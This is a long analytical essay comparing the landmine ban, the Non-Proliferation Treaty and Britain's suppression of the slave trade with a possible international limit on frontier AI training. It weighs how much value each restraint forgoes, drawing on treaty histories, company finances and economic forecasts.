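Withdrawal from the landmine treaty normally takes effect six months after notice. Under an unusual rule, though, a state that is in an armed conflict when the six months end must wait until the conflict is over. A government that expects a war therefore has a reason to leave early, before it knows whether it will need mines.

Ukraine, already at war, announced in July 2025 that it had decided to "suspend the operation" of the Mine Ban Treaty, citing the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties without specifying a provision (the United Nations' *Ukraine* (2025)). The other parties rejected this at their meeting in Geneva that December, and their final report affirmed that the treaty does not allow suspension. On their reading, Ukraine is still bound by the treaty and is openly defecting from it. Human Rights Watch reports that Ukraine has since acquired, produced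 and used newly assembled mines, including some delivered by drone.

The value of mines rose more for Ukraine than for any other party, so this fits the low-value explanation. But Ukraine had not fully complied even before then. It was due to destroy its stocks by June 2010 and never finished, according to ICBL-CMC. Greece also missed its deadline, in 2008, and still has mines, but it has not left the treaty or started using them.

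### The closest thing to a natural experiment

The invasion of Ukraine suddenly changed the value of mines, much more for some parties to the landmine treaty than for others, while the treaty's text stayed the same. This allows a comparison between the parties most exposed to Russia and the rest.

Eight parties to the landmine treaty had a land border with Russia when its invasion of Ukraine began. Five of them have left, and Ukraine has tried to suspend the treaty. Norway and Belarus, Russia's ally, have stayed. None of the more than 150 other parties has withdrawn. The Antarctic and space treaties don't allow such a clear comparison.

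Norway is the exception that most needs explaining. It belongs to NATO and also borders Russia, but that border is only about 200 kilometers long and runs through thinly populated Arctic country, so mines may be less useful there. Norway also hosted the conference that adopted the treaty, and its foreign minister said in 2025 that weakening the commitment would make it easier for warring parties elsewhere to use mines again. The low value of mines to Norway and its moral commitment could both explain why it stayed in the treaty.

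Lebanon, by contrast, joined the Mine Ban Treaty on 1 May 2026, during an armed conflict, after years of citing its security situation as an obstacle. Human Rights Watch's *Lebanon Joins Mine Ban Treaty* (2026) treats this as proof that a country in crisis can still accept the ban. Countries threatened by a neighbor do not all want mines, and Lebanon gave up less by joining than Poland would have by staying. Lebanon says it has never produced or exported antipersonnel mines, and those already in its soil have harmed its people for decades.

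The comparison has several weaknesses. Four of the five governments that left acted on a joint recommendation and Finland followed within weeks, so the exits are closer to one or two observations than to five. The exits also came more than three years after the invasion. By March 2025 Donald Trump had returned to office, and European governments doubted that the United States would defend them. The United States had also weakened the norm against mines by sending them to Ukraine a few months earlier. Arms control was failing more widely, since the INF Treaty had ended in 2019 and New START was due to expire in 2026. Any of these changes might have led governments to leave even if they valued mines no more than before.

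The comparison is also limited because Russia never joined the mine ban. Japan's exit from the naval treaty freed the United States to build more battleships, but Poland lost no Russian restraint by leaving the mine ban. The mine exits therefore show what happens when forgone value rises for states that avoid little harm through their main adversary's restraint. If Russia had joined and kept its promises, Poland and Finland would have had a reason to stay, and the same rise in forgone value might not have driven them out.

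### Lithuania and cluster munitions

Lithuania left a related treaty, the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, before any party had given notice of withdrawal from the mine treaty. The convention bans weapons that scatter many small bombs over a wide area, some of which fail to explode and later kill civilians. Lithuania gave notice on 6 September 2024, and its exit took effect on 6 March 2025.

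Lithuania had been among the first to sign, and it said in the United Nations' *Lithuania* (2024) that it had hoped the other states in its region would follow. Estonia, Latvia, Finland, Poland and Russia never did. Their failure to join is a more plausible motive for withdrawing than it was in the case of mines, where Lithuania's NATO neighbors had joined the treaty. The war had also made the weapons look more useful, since both Russia and Ukraine were using them.

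Wan and colleagues attribute the cluster-munitions treaty to the way governments negotiated it. In the existing UN forum, a single objection could block any agreement, so a group of frustrated states started separate talks in 2007 with a shared goal and a two-year deadline. The talks included campaign groups and allowed voting, so no state had a veto. Wan and colleagues recommend the same approach for autonomous weapons, because standards tend to spread once set. But the United States, Russia and China did not sign the cluster-munitions treaty. Negotiating without reluctant states can produce a strict rule, but it will apply mostly to countries that value the weapon less.

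The mine ban offers some evidence that standards spread, since the United States followed most of it for years without joining. That restraint has weakened. Abramson reports that in December 2025 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered a new policy that would lift geographic limits on American mines and let commanders decide where to use mines designed to deactivate themselves. The *Landmine Monitor* for 2026 lists the United States as a possible new user, according to The National.

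Most parties have kept to the mine ban. The treaty had 162 parties in November 2026, and 157 of them report having no stocks. By Human Rights Watch's count, 94 countries have destroyed more than 55 million mines. Some of these countries have little use for mines, but others have fought rebels or neighbors since joining. In July 2025, Thailand accused Cambodia of laying new mines along their disputed border, which Cambodia denies. Both countries are parties, and neither has given notice to leave.

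## Nuclear non-proliferation and the suppression of the slave trade

Poland and Finland did without antipersonnel mines until a nearby war made them want them again. If the necessity version of the claim is right, any agreement that forbids something valuable should end the same way. The two strongest possible counterexamples are nuclear non-proliferation and the suppression of the slave trade. Many countries that could have built nuclear weapons have gone without them for more than fifty years. In the nineteenth century, Britain gave up a profitable trade in slaves and spent decades making other countries give it up.

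### The nuclear bargain

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in July 1968 and took effect in March 1970. It recognizes as nuclear-weapon states the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other party promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that its civilian nuclear material stays in civilian use. In return, the treaty protects the other parties' right to civilian nuclear technology and commits the five nuclear-weapon states to pursue disarmament.

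The five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty have kept their weapons. Nine countries had an estimated 12,241 warheads in January 2025, about 90 percent of them American or Russian, according to a Stockholm research institute cited in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). The other four nuclear-armed countries are India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the treaty, and North Korea, which left it. So the states that valued the weapon most either gave up almost nothing by joining or stayed out, much as the heaviest users of landmines stayed out of the mine ban. Most other members had no prospect of building a bomb, so they gave up little too. Countries that had the means to build one and seriously considered it are more useful for testing whether restraint lasts only when little is given up.

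### Four countries that considered the bomb

West Germany promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its own territory, which left it free to make them elsewhere or share another country's. In 1957 Chancellor Konrad Adenauer described battlefield nuclear weapons as a further development of artillery. His defense minister then secretly agreed with France and Italy to work on nuclear weapons together. Charles de Gaulle canceled the agreements after taking power in France in 1958. Historians disagree about whether Adenauer wanted a German bomb or mainly a bargaining chip. He clearly valued the option, because in 1967 he called the draft Non-Proliferation Treaty a "Morgenthau Plan squared", after a wartime American proposal to strip Germany of its industry. West Germany signed the treaty in 1969, under a new government, and ratified it in 1975.

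In December 1964, two months after China's first nuclear test, Japan's prime minister, Satō Eisaku, told the American ambassador that if other countries had the bomb, it was only common sense to have it too. A few years later, scholars working secretly for a government research office concluded that Japan could build a plutonium bomb but advised against it because it would alarm China and the Soviet Union and leave Japan isolated. Japan signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970 and ratified it in 1976. It kept the right to separate plutonium from used reactor fuel, which preserved much of its ability to build a weapon later. The treaty permits this, and for a country that wants insurance more than an arsenal, being able to build a weapon partly substitutes for having one.

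South Korea went further than Japan. After the United States withdrew about 20,000 troops from the country in 1970 and 1971, President Park Chung-hee started a secret weapons program and arranged to buy a French plant for separating plutonium. South Korea ratified the treaty in April 1975 but kept trying to buy the plant. In June, Park told an American journalist that his country would have to develop its own weapons if it lost American nuclear protection. The United States threatened to withhold loans for a reactor and to review its whole relationship with South Korea, and South Korea canceled the purchase in January 1976.

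Sweden had no ally to protect it. Its military researchers had studied the bomb since the 1940s, its supreme commander publicly asked for one in 1954, and planners wanted about 100 small weapons to use against a Soviet invasion. The governing Social Democrats were divided and kept postponing the decision. By the 1960s many officers had also lost interest, since the money would have come from aircraft and other conventional forces. Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. It is a weaker example than South Korea of a country giving up something it valued, because by then the Swedes doubted that the bomb was worth its price.

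### What made up for the loss

The most important compensation was American protection. In a 2019 study, Rosenthal and Stern argue that a state whose security needs are met without nuclear weapons has no incentive to acquire them, and they give NATO and the American alliance with Japan as examples. AI Safety Fundamentals, which runs courses on AI policy, reprints part of the study in *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*.

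An alliance counts as a substitute under the definition of forgone value, because it provides much of the safety that a bomb would. Defenders of the necessity version can therefore reply that West Germany and Japan gave up little. But an ally had to trust an American president to risk American cities on its behalf, and Britain and France wanted their own weapons despite having the same guarantee. In South Korea, Park doubted the guarantee so much that he started a weapons program. South Korea gave up more than West Germany did, and it did so because the United States could threaten to withdraw its remaining protection.

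Civilian nuclear help was both a reward and a source of leverage. Countries without their own enrichment plants depended on imported reactor fuel, much of it American. Rosenthal and Stern note that US nuclear cooperation agreements give the United States the right to stop helping any partner that tests a weapon or violates its inspection agreement.

Inspections reassured each country that its neighbors were not building a bomb, so it could expect to be somewhat safer in return for its own restraint. But West German and Japanese companies feared that inspectors would learn their trade secrets, while companies in the nuclear-weapon states would face no inspections. In December 1967 the United States and Britain offered to open their civilian plants to IAEA inspectors, which removed part of this commercial disadvantage.

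Both superpowers also pushed for the treaty. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) summarizes an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the treaty became possible only once the United States and the Soviet Union were vulnerable to each other and both saw an advantage in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. A 1946 American plan to put atomic energy under international control had failed, in their view because the Soviet Union thought it would preserve the American lead. By August 1967 the two governments could present identical drafts. The Soviet Union particularly wanted to keep nuclear weapons away from West Germany, and to satisfy the Soviets the United States had to drop plans for a nuclear fleet shared among NATO allies.

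Ukraine received a similar mixture of payment and pressure. It inherited about 1,900 long-range warheads when the Soviet Union dissolved, although Moscow still controlled the launch codes. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give them up and joined the treaty. In return it received reactor fuel, American money for dismantling the weapons, and assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain that they would respect its borders. Russia broke its assurance twenty years later by seizing Crimea. Ukraine's experience may make other governments less willing to accept such a promise in place of a weapon.

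South Korea has since come under the kind of growing threat that led Poland and Finland to leave the mine ban. North Korea, which withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, tested its first bomb in 2006. Having a bomb became more valuable to South Korea, and polls there now often find about 70 percent of the public in favor of one. South Korea has nevertheless stayed in the treaty. In response to the bomb's growing appeal, the United States promised in 2023 to consult South Korea more closely about nuclear planning and to send a nuclear-armed submarine to visit, and South Korea repeated its commitment not to build nuclear weapons. The United States also protected Poland and Finland, but it had no reason to offer them anything for doing without mines, since it had never joined the mine ban itself.

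### Does the treaty deserve credit?

NTI's *Risky Business* credits the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the wider system around it with preventing a world of 30 or 40 nuclear states. Failed predictions of proliferation are poor evidence for this. In 1960 John F. Kennedy warned that 10, 15 or 20 countries might have nuclear weapons by the end of 1964. Only China joined the nuclear powers in that time, so his forecast had failed four years before the treaty existed.

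In 2016, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to measure the treaty's effect while allowing for the selection effect. A simple comparison of members with non-members would count countries that never wanted a bomb as successes of the treaty. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify in each year, given its circumstances, then matched members with non-members that looked similar and compared how often the two groups sought nuclear weapons. The estimated chance that a country pursued them in a given year was 6.65 percent outside the treaty and 1.14 percent inside it, according to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*. CSIS, a Washington think tank, considers this the most credible statistical answer so far.

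The study's main weakness is that matching accounts only for what researchers can observe. A government that wants a bomb has good reason to hide that, so two countries that look alike on paper may differ in whether they want one. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that such hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse the result. They also had few cases, and historians often disagree about when a secret program began or ended. Changing the dates of a handful of programs can alter such studies' findings. Of 13 statistical studies that Fuhrmann and Lupu list, six found less proliferation among members, while seven found mixed results or no clear relationship.

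Even if the estimate is right, it doesn't separate the effect of the legal promise from the effects of the inspections, access to technology and risk of penalties for cheating that come with membership. The estimate also covers countries that wanted the bomb only slightly, so it cannot show how much the average member gave up. The earlier dispute between von Stein and Simmons over the IMF rule was about the same problem of who chooses to join, but here researchers have far fewer cases.

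The treaty also did not stop Iraq, Libya and North Korea from secretly pursuing weapons while they were members. Yet CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* points out that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections, and that only North Korea has left.

### The treaty after the 2026 conference

The treaty's 191 parties review it about every five years. The latest conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, as those of 2015 and 2022 had. The United States and Iran argued over a sentence stating that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons, according to Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). Do Hung Viet, the Vietnamese diplomat who presided, asked the conference to agree at least on improving the review process,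 but Russia, China and Iran blocked that too, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026). Afterwards he called a third failure "disastrous for this regime", the Arms Control Association reports.

These failures do not change anyone's legal obligations. The European Leadership Network's *The NPT after New York* (2026) reports that a very large share of members remain committed to the treaty even as their positions harden. The more serious danger is that a member leaves the treaty. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reported such a debate in November, after American and Israeli attacks on Iran that President Trump said were meant to stop it from getting a bomb.

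NTI also argues that the political conditions that made the treaty possible no longer exist. If restraint depended on American protection and on agreement between the two superpowers about proliferation, it should weaken when allies doubt that protection and the superpowers no longer agree. No American ally has left the treaty yet, although the conditions have worsened only recently.

### Britain's ban on the slave trade

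Just before abolition, British ships carried about half of the Africans that Europeans and Americans transported across the Atlantic as slaves, and British colonies grew 55 percent of the world's sugar. In 1807 Parliament banned British subjects from trading in slaves, stopped slave imports into the British West Indies and closed British ports to foreign slave traders.

Abolitionists expected other countries to follow Britain in banning the slave trade. Several agreed in principle, including the United States, France, Spain and Portugal, but they did little to enforce their promises. International law did not let a British warship stop a foreign merchant ship in peacetime, so a slave trader could escape by raising another country's flag. Britain therefore negotiated treaties that gave each side's navy the right to search the other's merchant ships. It also sought courts with judges from both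 countries, and the power to condemn a ship equipped to carry slaves even if it had none on board.

The Royal Navy kept a squadron off West Africa from 1819 to 1869, with fewer than ten ships on station before 1835 and about thirty from 1844 to the early 1850s. At first it achieved little. An average of about 525,000 slaves per decade still crossed the Atlantic from 1811 to 1850, and in the late 1840s the yearly number leaving West Africa was close to its all-time peak. Traders could switch flags as long as a few remained usable.

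### A cost of 1.8 percent of national income

Kaufmann and Pape (1999) estimate in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* that Britain lost about 5,000 lives in its campaign against the slave trade, mostly to disease, and that the campaign cost it 1.78 percent of its national income a year from 1808 to 1867. By comparison, rich countries' untied development aid averaged 0.23 percent of their national product between 1975 and 1996.

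| Source of the loss | Percent of national income a year |
|---|---|
| The slave trade, including goods sold to slave traders | 0.55 |
| Reduced exports to the British West Indies | 0.54 |
| Higher sugar prices for British consumers | 0.24 |
| Shipping sugar | 0.23 |
| Reduced exports to West Africa | 0.17 |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09 |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08 |
| Naval, legal and diplomatic costs | 0.05 |
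| Published total | 1.78 |

The items add up to 1.95 percent, not 1.78. The difference equals the entry for exports to West Africa, which may overlap with the goods sold to slave traders.

The money the government paid out for patrols and compensation was only 0.14 percent of national income a year. Most of the rest of the estimated cost is business that Britain would supposedly have done if it had kept trading in slaves. The more easily merchants, ships and sailors found other profitable work, the smaller this loss was. The estimate also includes costs that the ban on the trade did not require. Parliament paid compensation because it freed the slaves in the colonies in 1833. Sugar was expensive partly because Parliament taxed foreign sugar to protect colonial planters, a tax that cost consumers more than £5 million a year from 1835 to 1846.

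The main historical challenge to the estimate comes from Eric Williams's *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), which argued that sugar slavery was already declining and that abolition served British capitalism. If so, Britain gave up little. Kaufmann and Pape consider this argument discredited. Sugar output in the slave colonies reached a record in 1805, and Britain's share of both sugar and slaving was rising. In the 35 years after abolition, British West Indian production fell by nearly a quarter, while production in competing slave economies more than tripled. Some historians, including Selwyn Carrington and David Ryden, still argue that the British planters were in trouble by 1807, partly because they were producing more sugar than they could sell at a good price.

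*The Effects on Europe of the Slave Trade or British Imperialism* describes the slave trade as quite a small part of Britain's trade, too small to explain the country's prosperity. This is compatible with a loss of half a percent of national income, and it suggests that Britain did not risk ruin. The loss was large compared with what countries usually spend on behalf of foreigners, but the British economy kept growing despite it.

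### Why Britain kept paying

The British knew that abolition would be expensive when they gave up the slave trade. In Sheffield, 769 cutlery makers petitioned against the trade in 1789 even though they expected to lose exports to Africa. The £20 million that Parliament paid slave owners shocked a country already deep in debt. Abolitionists often understated the cost of the next step, but their opponents publicized it energetically.

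Britain got little in return for suppressing the slave trade. British planters would have gained if rival colonies had also lost their supply of slaves, but by the late 1830s, when Britain began to press hardest, the planters had little political influence. For most Britons, success would have meant more expensive sugar. Suppression spared Africans from harm, but they had no vote in Parliament.

Kaufmann and Pape attribute Britain's suppression of the slave trade to religion and party politics. Many abolitionists were Protestants outside the Church of England who believed God would punish the whole nation for slavery. They also associated the planters with the aristocrats and bishops who denied them equal rights at home. After the electoral reform of 1832, these Protestants made up about a fifth of the voters, which was often more than the gap between the two main parties, so no government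 could safely ignore them. In 1850 the House of Commons defeated a motion to withdraw the African squadron. A study by Gwee and Tan of the votes on ending the patrols, discussed in Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), found that principled opposition to the slave trade was the main reason for supporting the patrols.

Britain never reopened its own slave trade, but its policy was not entirely consistent. In 1846, while Britain was still chasing slave ships, Parliament decided to tax foreign and British sugar equally. This made slave-grown sugar cheaper for British consumers and increased the demand for slaves in Brazil and Cuba.

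The suppression of the slave trade is the best counterexample to the claim that restraint lasts only when little is given up. Britain gave up something valuable for sixty years without compensation, without being forced by anyone stronger, and without gaining much from other countries' restraint. But this was mostly one country acting under its own laws. Whether an international agreement can produce the same result depends on why other countries eventually stopped trading slaves.

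### Why other countries stopped

Britain paid Portugal £300,000 in 1815 and Spain £400,000 in 1817 in return for promises to restrict the slave trade. The payments helped to get signatures, but illegal slaving continued for decades.

Force worked better against weak states. In 1839 Parliament authorized the navy to search Portuguese ships without Portugal's consent, and Portugal accepted a satisfactory treaty in 1842. Brazil had promised in 1826 to end the trade but kept importing slaves. In 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbors and burned slave ships, and within months Brazil began to enforce its ban. Cuba, a Spanish colony, banned further imports in 1867, also under British pressure. Kaufmann and Pape calculate that direct British efforts eliminated about 80 percent of the Atlantic slave trade.

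Britain could not treat strong states the same way. France agreed to mutual searches in 1831, but British seizures of French ships caused so much anger that Britain had to accept the agreement's suspension in 1845. France's part in the trade ended after the 1848 revolution, when the new government freed the slaves in its colonies. The United States had banned slave imports in 1808 but refused to let Britain search ships flying the American flag. Britain backed down in 1841 and again in 1858. The Americans agreed to searches only in 1862, during their civil war over slavery.

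Martinez gives the law a larger role in *Slave Trade on Trial*, arguing that people deliberately ended the trade because they had come to regard it as an unconscionable violation of human rights, and that treaties, enforced by international and national courts, were central to the effort. Moral opinion clearly mattered in Britain, and probably in France and the northern United States. Moral opinion is less persuasive as the main explanation for Brazil and Cuba, where importing slaves was no less valuable to planters than before. Both signed or accepted agreements but ignored them until British pressure became hard to resist.

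The trade has not returned since 1867, but this is weaker evidence of durable restraint than it seems. Slavery itself ended in the United States in 1865, in Cuba in 1886 and in Brazil in 1888. After that, the Americas had no large legal market for enslaved people, so keeping the ban required little sacrifice, unlike in the sixty years before 1867.

### Who did the restraining

In both cases, states gave up something valuable and the restraint has lasted, usually because a stronger state compensated the weaker ones or forced them to comply. The United States protected South Korea and could threaten to withdraw that protection. Britain paid Portugal and later searched its ships without its permission. Britain's own restraint is the exception, because it came from the beliefs and votes of its citizens.

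Britain gave up the slave trade before demanding that other countries do so, whereas the United States and the Soviet Union kept their nuclear weapons while asking others to do without them. But neither case shows a state making an equal give up something valuable. Britain retreated when the United States and France resisted, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty left the American and Soviet arsenals in place. The treaty is therefore a weak precedent for an agreement in which the two leading AI powers would restrain themselves as well as others.

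## What a limit on frontier AI would give up

Britain could pay Portugal and then search its ships, but neither the United States nor China could make the other hold back on AI, so both would have to think a limit was worth keeping. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei calls the idea of stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argues that if one company does not build powerful AI, others will do so nearly as fast, and that if every democracy stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. He does not see how anyone could persuade those countries to stop, given AI's "incredible economic and military value" and the lack of any real means of enforcement. He calls this a trap, because AI is "such a glittering prize" that civilization will struggle to impose any restraint on it.

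This argument attributes failure to both high value and weak enforcement without separating them. Amodei's main evidence is that American policymakers have largely rejected even chip export controls and modest regulation, which he attributes to the "trillions of dollars per year" at stake. That is evidence that a rich industry is hard to regulate at home, but weaker evidence about whether two governments would each accept a limit if the other did too. His company also gains if investors believe that so much money is at stake, although he called for a slowdown himself that September (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*).

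### The eight-dimension comparison

Dasdan makes the same case more systematically by comparing AI with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Four of his eight dimensions of comparison are relevant to what a limit would give up.

| | Chemical and biological weapons | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic value | Limited, military only | High, military only | Extreme, military and economic |
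| Separating civilian from military use | Partly possible | Possible | Impossible |
| Substitutes | Conventional arms | Conventional arms | None |
| Motives | Military only | Military only | Military and economic |

The other four (verification, reputation, barriers to entry and the time available) mostly concern how hard an agreement would be to reach or police. Dasdan cites sources only for reputation and time, and he asserts all four ratings in the table without evidence. They could be right, but each needs checking.

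On strategic value, he lists uses of AI, from cyber operations to automation, without measuring any of them. His analysis concerns systems that approach or exceed human-level general intelligence, so calling AI's value "extreme" is a forecast. He also understates the value of nuclear technology by calling it purely military. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of early attempts to control the atom, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) found that policymakers in the 1940s ruled out a simple ban because they expected great benefits from nuclear technology. Its economic value was still unclear then, whereas AI is already a major commercial product. The contrast is therefore real, but it is smaller than the table suggests.

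The "none" under substitutes is the weakest rating. Dasdan explains it by saying that whoever restrains itself falls irreversibly behind. That applies when one party restrains itself alone, but he writes elsewhere in the paper that relative positions stay the same if everyone does. He also does not consider the most obvious substitute for a more capable model, the model people already have. A limit on training new systems could leave existing ones on sale, and companies could keep finding uses for them. Such a limit would give up only what future models would add beyond what people could still get from present ones. That could be very large, but it is smaller than the value of AI as a whole.

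The rating on motives adds little, because "military and economic" already appears under strategic value. AI scores worst on both motives and strategic value for the same reason.

The rating on separating civilian from military use has better support, since the same model can write business software and help plan an attack. A limit on frontier training would therefore make states give up civilian gains along with military ones. But separability is a matter of degree. Vaynman and Volpe distinguish between how easily an inspector can tell military uses from civilian ones and how deeply a technology is built into the economy and the armed forces. Both affect how much inspection an agreement needs and how many other secrets that inspection exposes.

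Dasdan cites the drone war in Ukraine as empirical confirmation. Both armies went from dozens of drones to thousands a month within two years, despite earlier international talks on governing weapons. But no agreement limited drones and the two countries were at war, so the episode shows how quickly armies adopt a useful weapon when nothing forbids it. Most of the drones were also remotely piloted.

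For readers who think AI's benefits will be modest, he also argues that even small gains are enough to prevent restraint, because no firm can safely forgo an advantage that its competitors take. If that were right, the size of the gains would not matter, and neither would the first row of his table. It would also imply that the Montreal Protocol should have failed, since a factory that kept using CFCs would have saved money.

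### Money already earned

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 and had to publish its accounts, which are firmer evidence than predictions. Its revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports revenue of $33.24 billion for the first nine months of 2026. By the end of October, sales were running at $81 billion a year, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut*.

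Anthropic does not yet make a steady profit. It made an operating loss of $8.06 billion in 2025, then earned $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and lost $567 million in the third. The much larger losses reported in headlines mostly reflect an accounting charge on notes that convert into shares. Mint reports that Goldman Sachs analysts do not expect the company to generate cash over a full year until 2030.

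This revenue measures the value of existing models, which a limit on new ones might not affect. It is uncertain how long the revenue would last under a limit, because customers pay a premium for the best model available. If nobody could release a better one, competitors would catch up and prices would probably fall, which would hurt the companies but benefit their customers.

CFCs were a small part of DuPont's business, and it expected to sell the replacements. Anthropic has no comparable business to fall back on. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's core plan as using AI to build better AI. According to him, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if this plan fails. A limit on frontier training would forbid the work the company says it most needs to do.

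### Money staked on expectations

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to invest $720–740 billion in 2026, mostly in data centers and chips, up from the $640 billion or more they planned in January (Fitzgerald 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). That is more than 2 percent of American national income, although the companies spend some of it abroad and not all of it on AI. For 2027, Bank of America thinks spending by the largest cloud companies could reach $1,163 billion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. Alphabet, Google's parent, expects to spend more than $300 billion alone, according to 聯合新聞網's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫*.

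Google, Meta and Amazon no longer pay for all their investments out of current income. Together they had $36.4 billion left after investments in the third quarter of 2025 but were about $45 billion short a year later, according to Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*, citing the Financial Times. The four biggest spenders lost nearly $900 billion in market value after reporting these results.

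This spending is a cost until it earns something, and without AI the money would have gone elsewhere, so it doesn't measure the value of AI. Under a limit, investors would lose the extra return they expect from more capable models, plus whatever they have already sunk into buildings and chips that would then earn less. The second loss grows every quarter. Anthropic alone has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and Daily Sabah reports that it must pay for many of them whether or not it uses them. By contrast, mining companies had no investments to write off when governments banned Antarctic mining.

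Investors disagree about what the returns will be. According to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*, some valued Anthropic at roughly $2 trillion in October and at about $1.5 trillion a week later, after the company disclosed some of its finances. Although the technology had hardly changed in those weeks, Anthropic's value briefly passed $2 trillion again on its first day of trading.

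### Gains from systems that do not exist yet

Most of the supposed gains from frontier AI are further in the future. Amodei does not think it much of a stretch to imagine AI developers, chipmakers and related companies earning about $3 trillion a year in an economy growing by 10 to 20 percent annually. He assumes a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of copies of a system that outperforms Nobel Prize winners in most fields.

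Economists' forecasts of AI's economic effects vary enormously. Daron Acemoglu of MIT estimated in 2024 that AI would raise American productivity by about half a percent over ten years. Dasdan gives his figure as 0.55 percent a year, but it is the total for the decade. Goldman Sachs predicted in 2023 that AI could raise world output by 7 percent over a similar period. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, two of the founders of Mechanize, reviewed the case for "explosive" growth of around 30 percent a year. They found it plausible if AI could replace most human labor, but thought nobody should be confident of it.

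| | Growth attributed to AI | Size of the economy after ten years, compared with one without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.55% in total (productivity only) | 1.006 times |
| Goldman Sachs | 7% in total | 1.07 times |
| Amodei's scenario | economy grows 10–20% a year | 2 to 5 times |
| Erdil and Besiroglu's scenario | economy grows 30% a year | 11 times |

The last two rows assume that an economy without AI would grow by 2 percent a year.

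These estimates fall on either side of the costliest restraint in the historical record, Britain's suppression of the slave trade, which cost an estimated 1.78 percent of national income a year. If Acemoglu is right, giving up AI's whole contribution to productivity would cost the United States less than a third of that share. That would still be about $165 billion a year by the end of the decade, far more than the $21 billion, even adjusted for inflation, that the EPA expected the Montreal Protocol to cost the country in total. In Amodei's scenario, a single year of forgone growth would cost several times Britain's annual loss as a share of national income, and the gap would widen every year.

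The low forecasts are also of little use for estimating what a limit on only new systems would give up. Acemoglu's estimate mostly covers tasks that AI of roughly the present kind could take over, and it leaves out the possibility that AI transforms science. A country could get much of the half a percent gain he estimates from models that already exist. Under the high forecasts, nearly all of the gain comes from systems that a limit would prevent.

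### What armed forces get from AI

Military value is harder to measure, because governments keep the evidence secret and companies advertise, but some uses have become public. The Wall Street Journal reported that American forces used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to the Washington Post, a targeting system that runs partly on Claude proposed hundreds of targets for the American strikes on Iran and ranked them by importance. The Pentagon also clashed with Anthropic in 2026 over the terms of military use of its models, a dispute Moran mentions. This suggests that the Pentagon wanted the models, since it would otherwise have had little reason to fight over them.

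These reports show that commanders use frontier models for urgent work, but not how much worse the operations would have gone with older software and more analysts. The forgone value depends on that difference. The United States struck thousands of targets in earlier wars without such models.

Some of the best-documented gains come from AI that is far from the frontier. In a 2025 study for CSIS, Kateryna Bondar reported that Ukrainian drones that steer themselves over the last stretch hit their targets about 70 to 80 percent of the time, compared with 10 to 20 percent for drones guided all the way by a pilot. The software runs on a cheap chip inside the drone. A limit on training the most capable general-purpose systems would not affect it, so an army could comply and still keep this advantage.

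Governments expect much more from AI than they have seen so far. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, ordered his department to become an "AI-first" fighting force. The White House's 2025 action plan treats unchallenged technological dominance as a matter of national security. China's 2017 development plan set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, and its military writes of "intelligentized" warfare. Vladimir Putin told Russian schoolchildren in 2017 that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. Officials have reason to exaggerate when they want a bigger budget or hope to impress a rival, but these governments are also spending heavily in line with what they say.

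### Does the value level off?

Zaidi and Dafoe give a reason to think AI would be harder to limit than nuclear weapons. The value of a nuclear arsenal levels off once a country has a *secure second strike*, meaning that enough of its weapons would survive any attack to retaliate with devastating force. If a hundred surviving warheads would destroy the attacker's cities, another hundred add little. But Zaidi and Dafoe see "no obvious plateau" in AI's strategic value.

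A plateau makes agreement easier because countries that have reached it give up little by stopping. This is one reason the superpowers could accept limits in the 1970s. Such countries can also tolerate some cheating, because a few hidden warheads add almost nothing. Kennedy's science adviser was willing to accept that risk with orbiting bombs. Without a plateau, even a small secret lead might be worth having, especially if it helped a country build the next system faster. A limit would then need much closer inspection.

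The contrast is probably too sharp, though. Zaidi and Dafoe make the point in one sentence of a list and say only that no plateau is visible "from the present vantage point". The nuclear plateau was not obvious to everyone either. China kept only a few hundred warheads for decades, as if more would add little, but the world total reached about 70,000 in the mid-1980s, nearly all American or Soviet. Both superpowers wanted to be able to destroy each other's weapons as well as retaliate, so additional warheads remained useful.

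AI may also have limits that nobody has reached yet. A system that finds targets faster does little for an army that has run out of missiles. Above all, a country with a secure second strike can still threaten to destroy a rival with better AI, which restricts what the rival can do with its lead.

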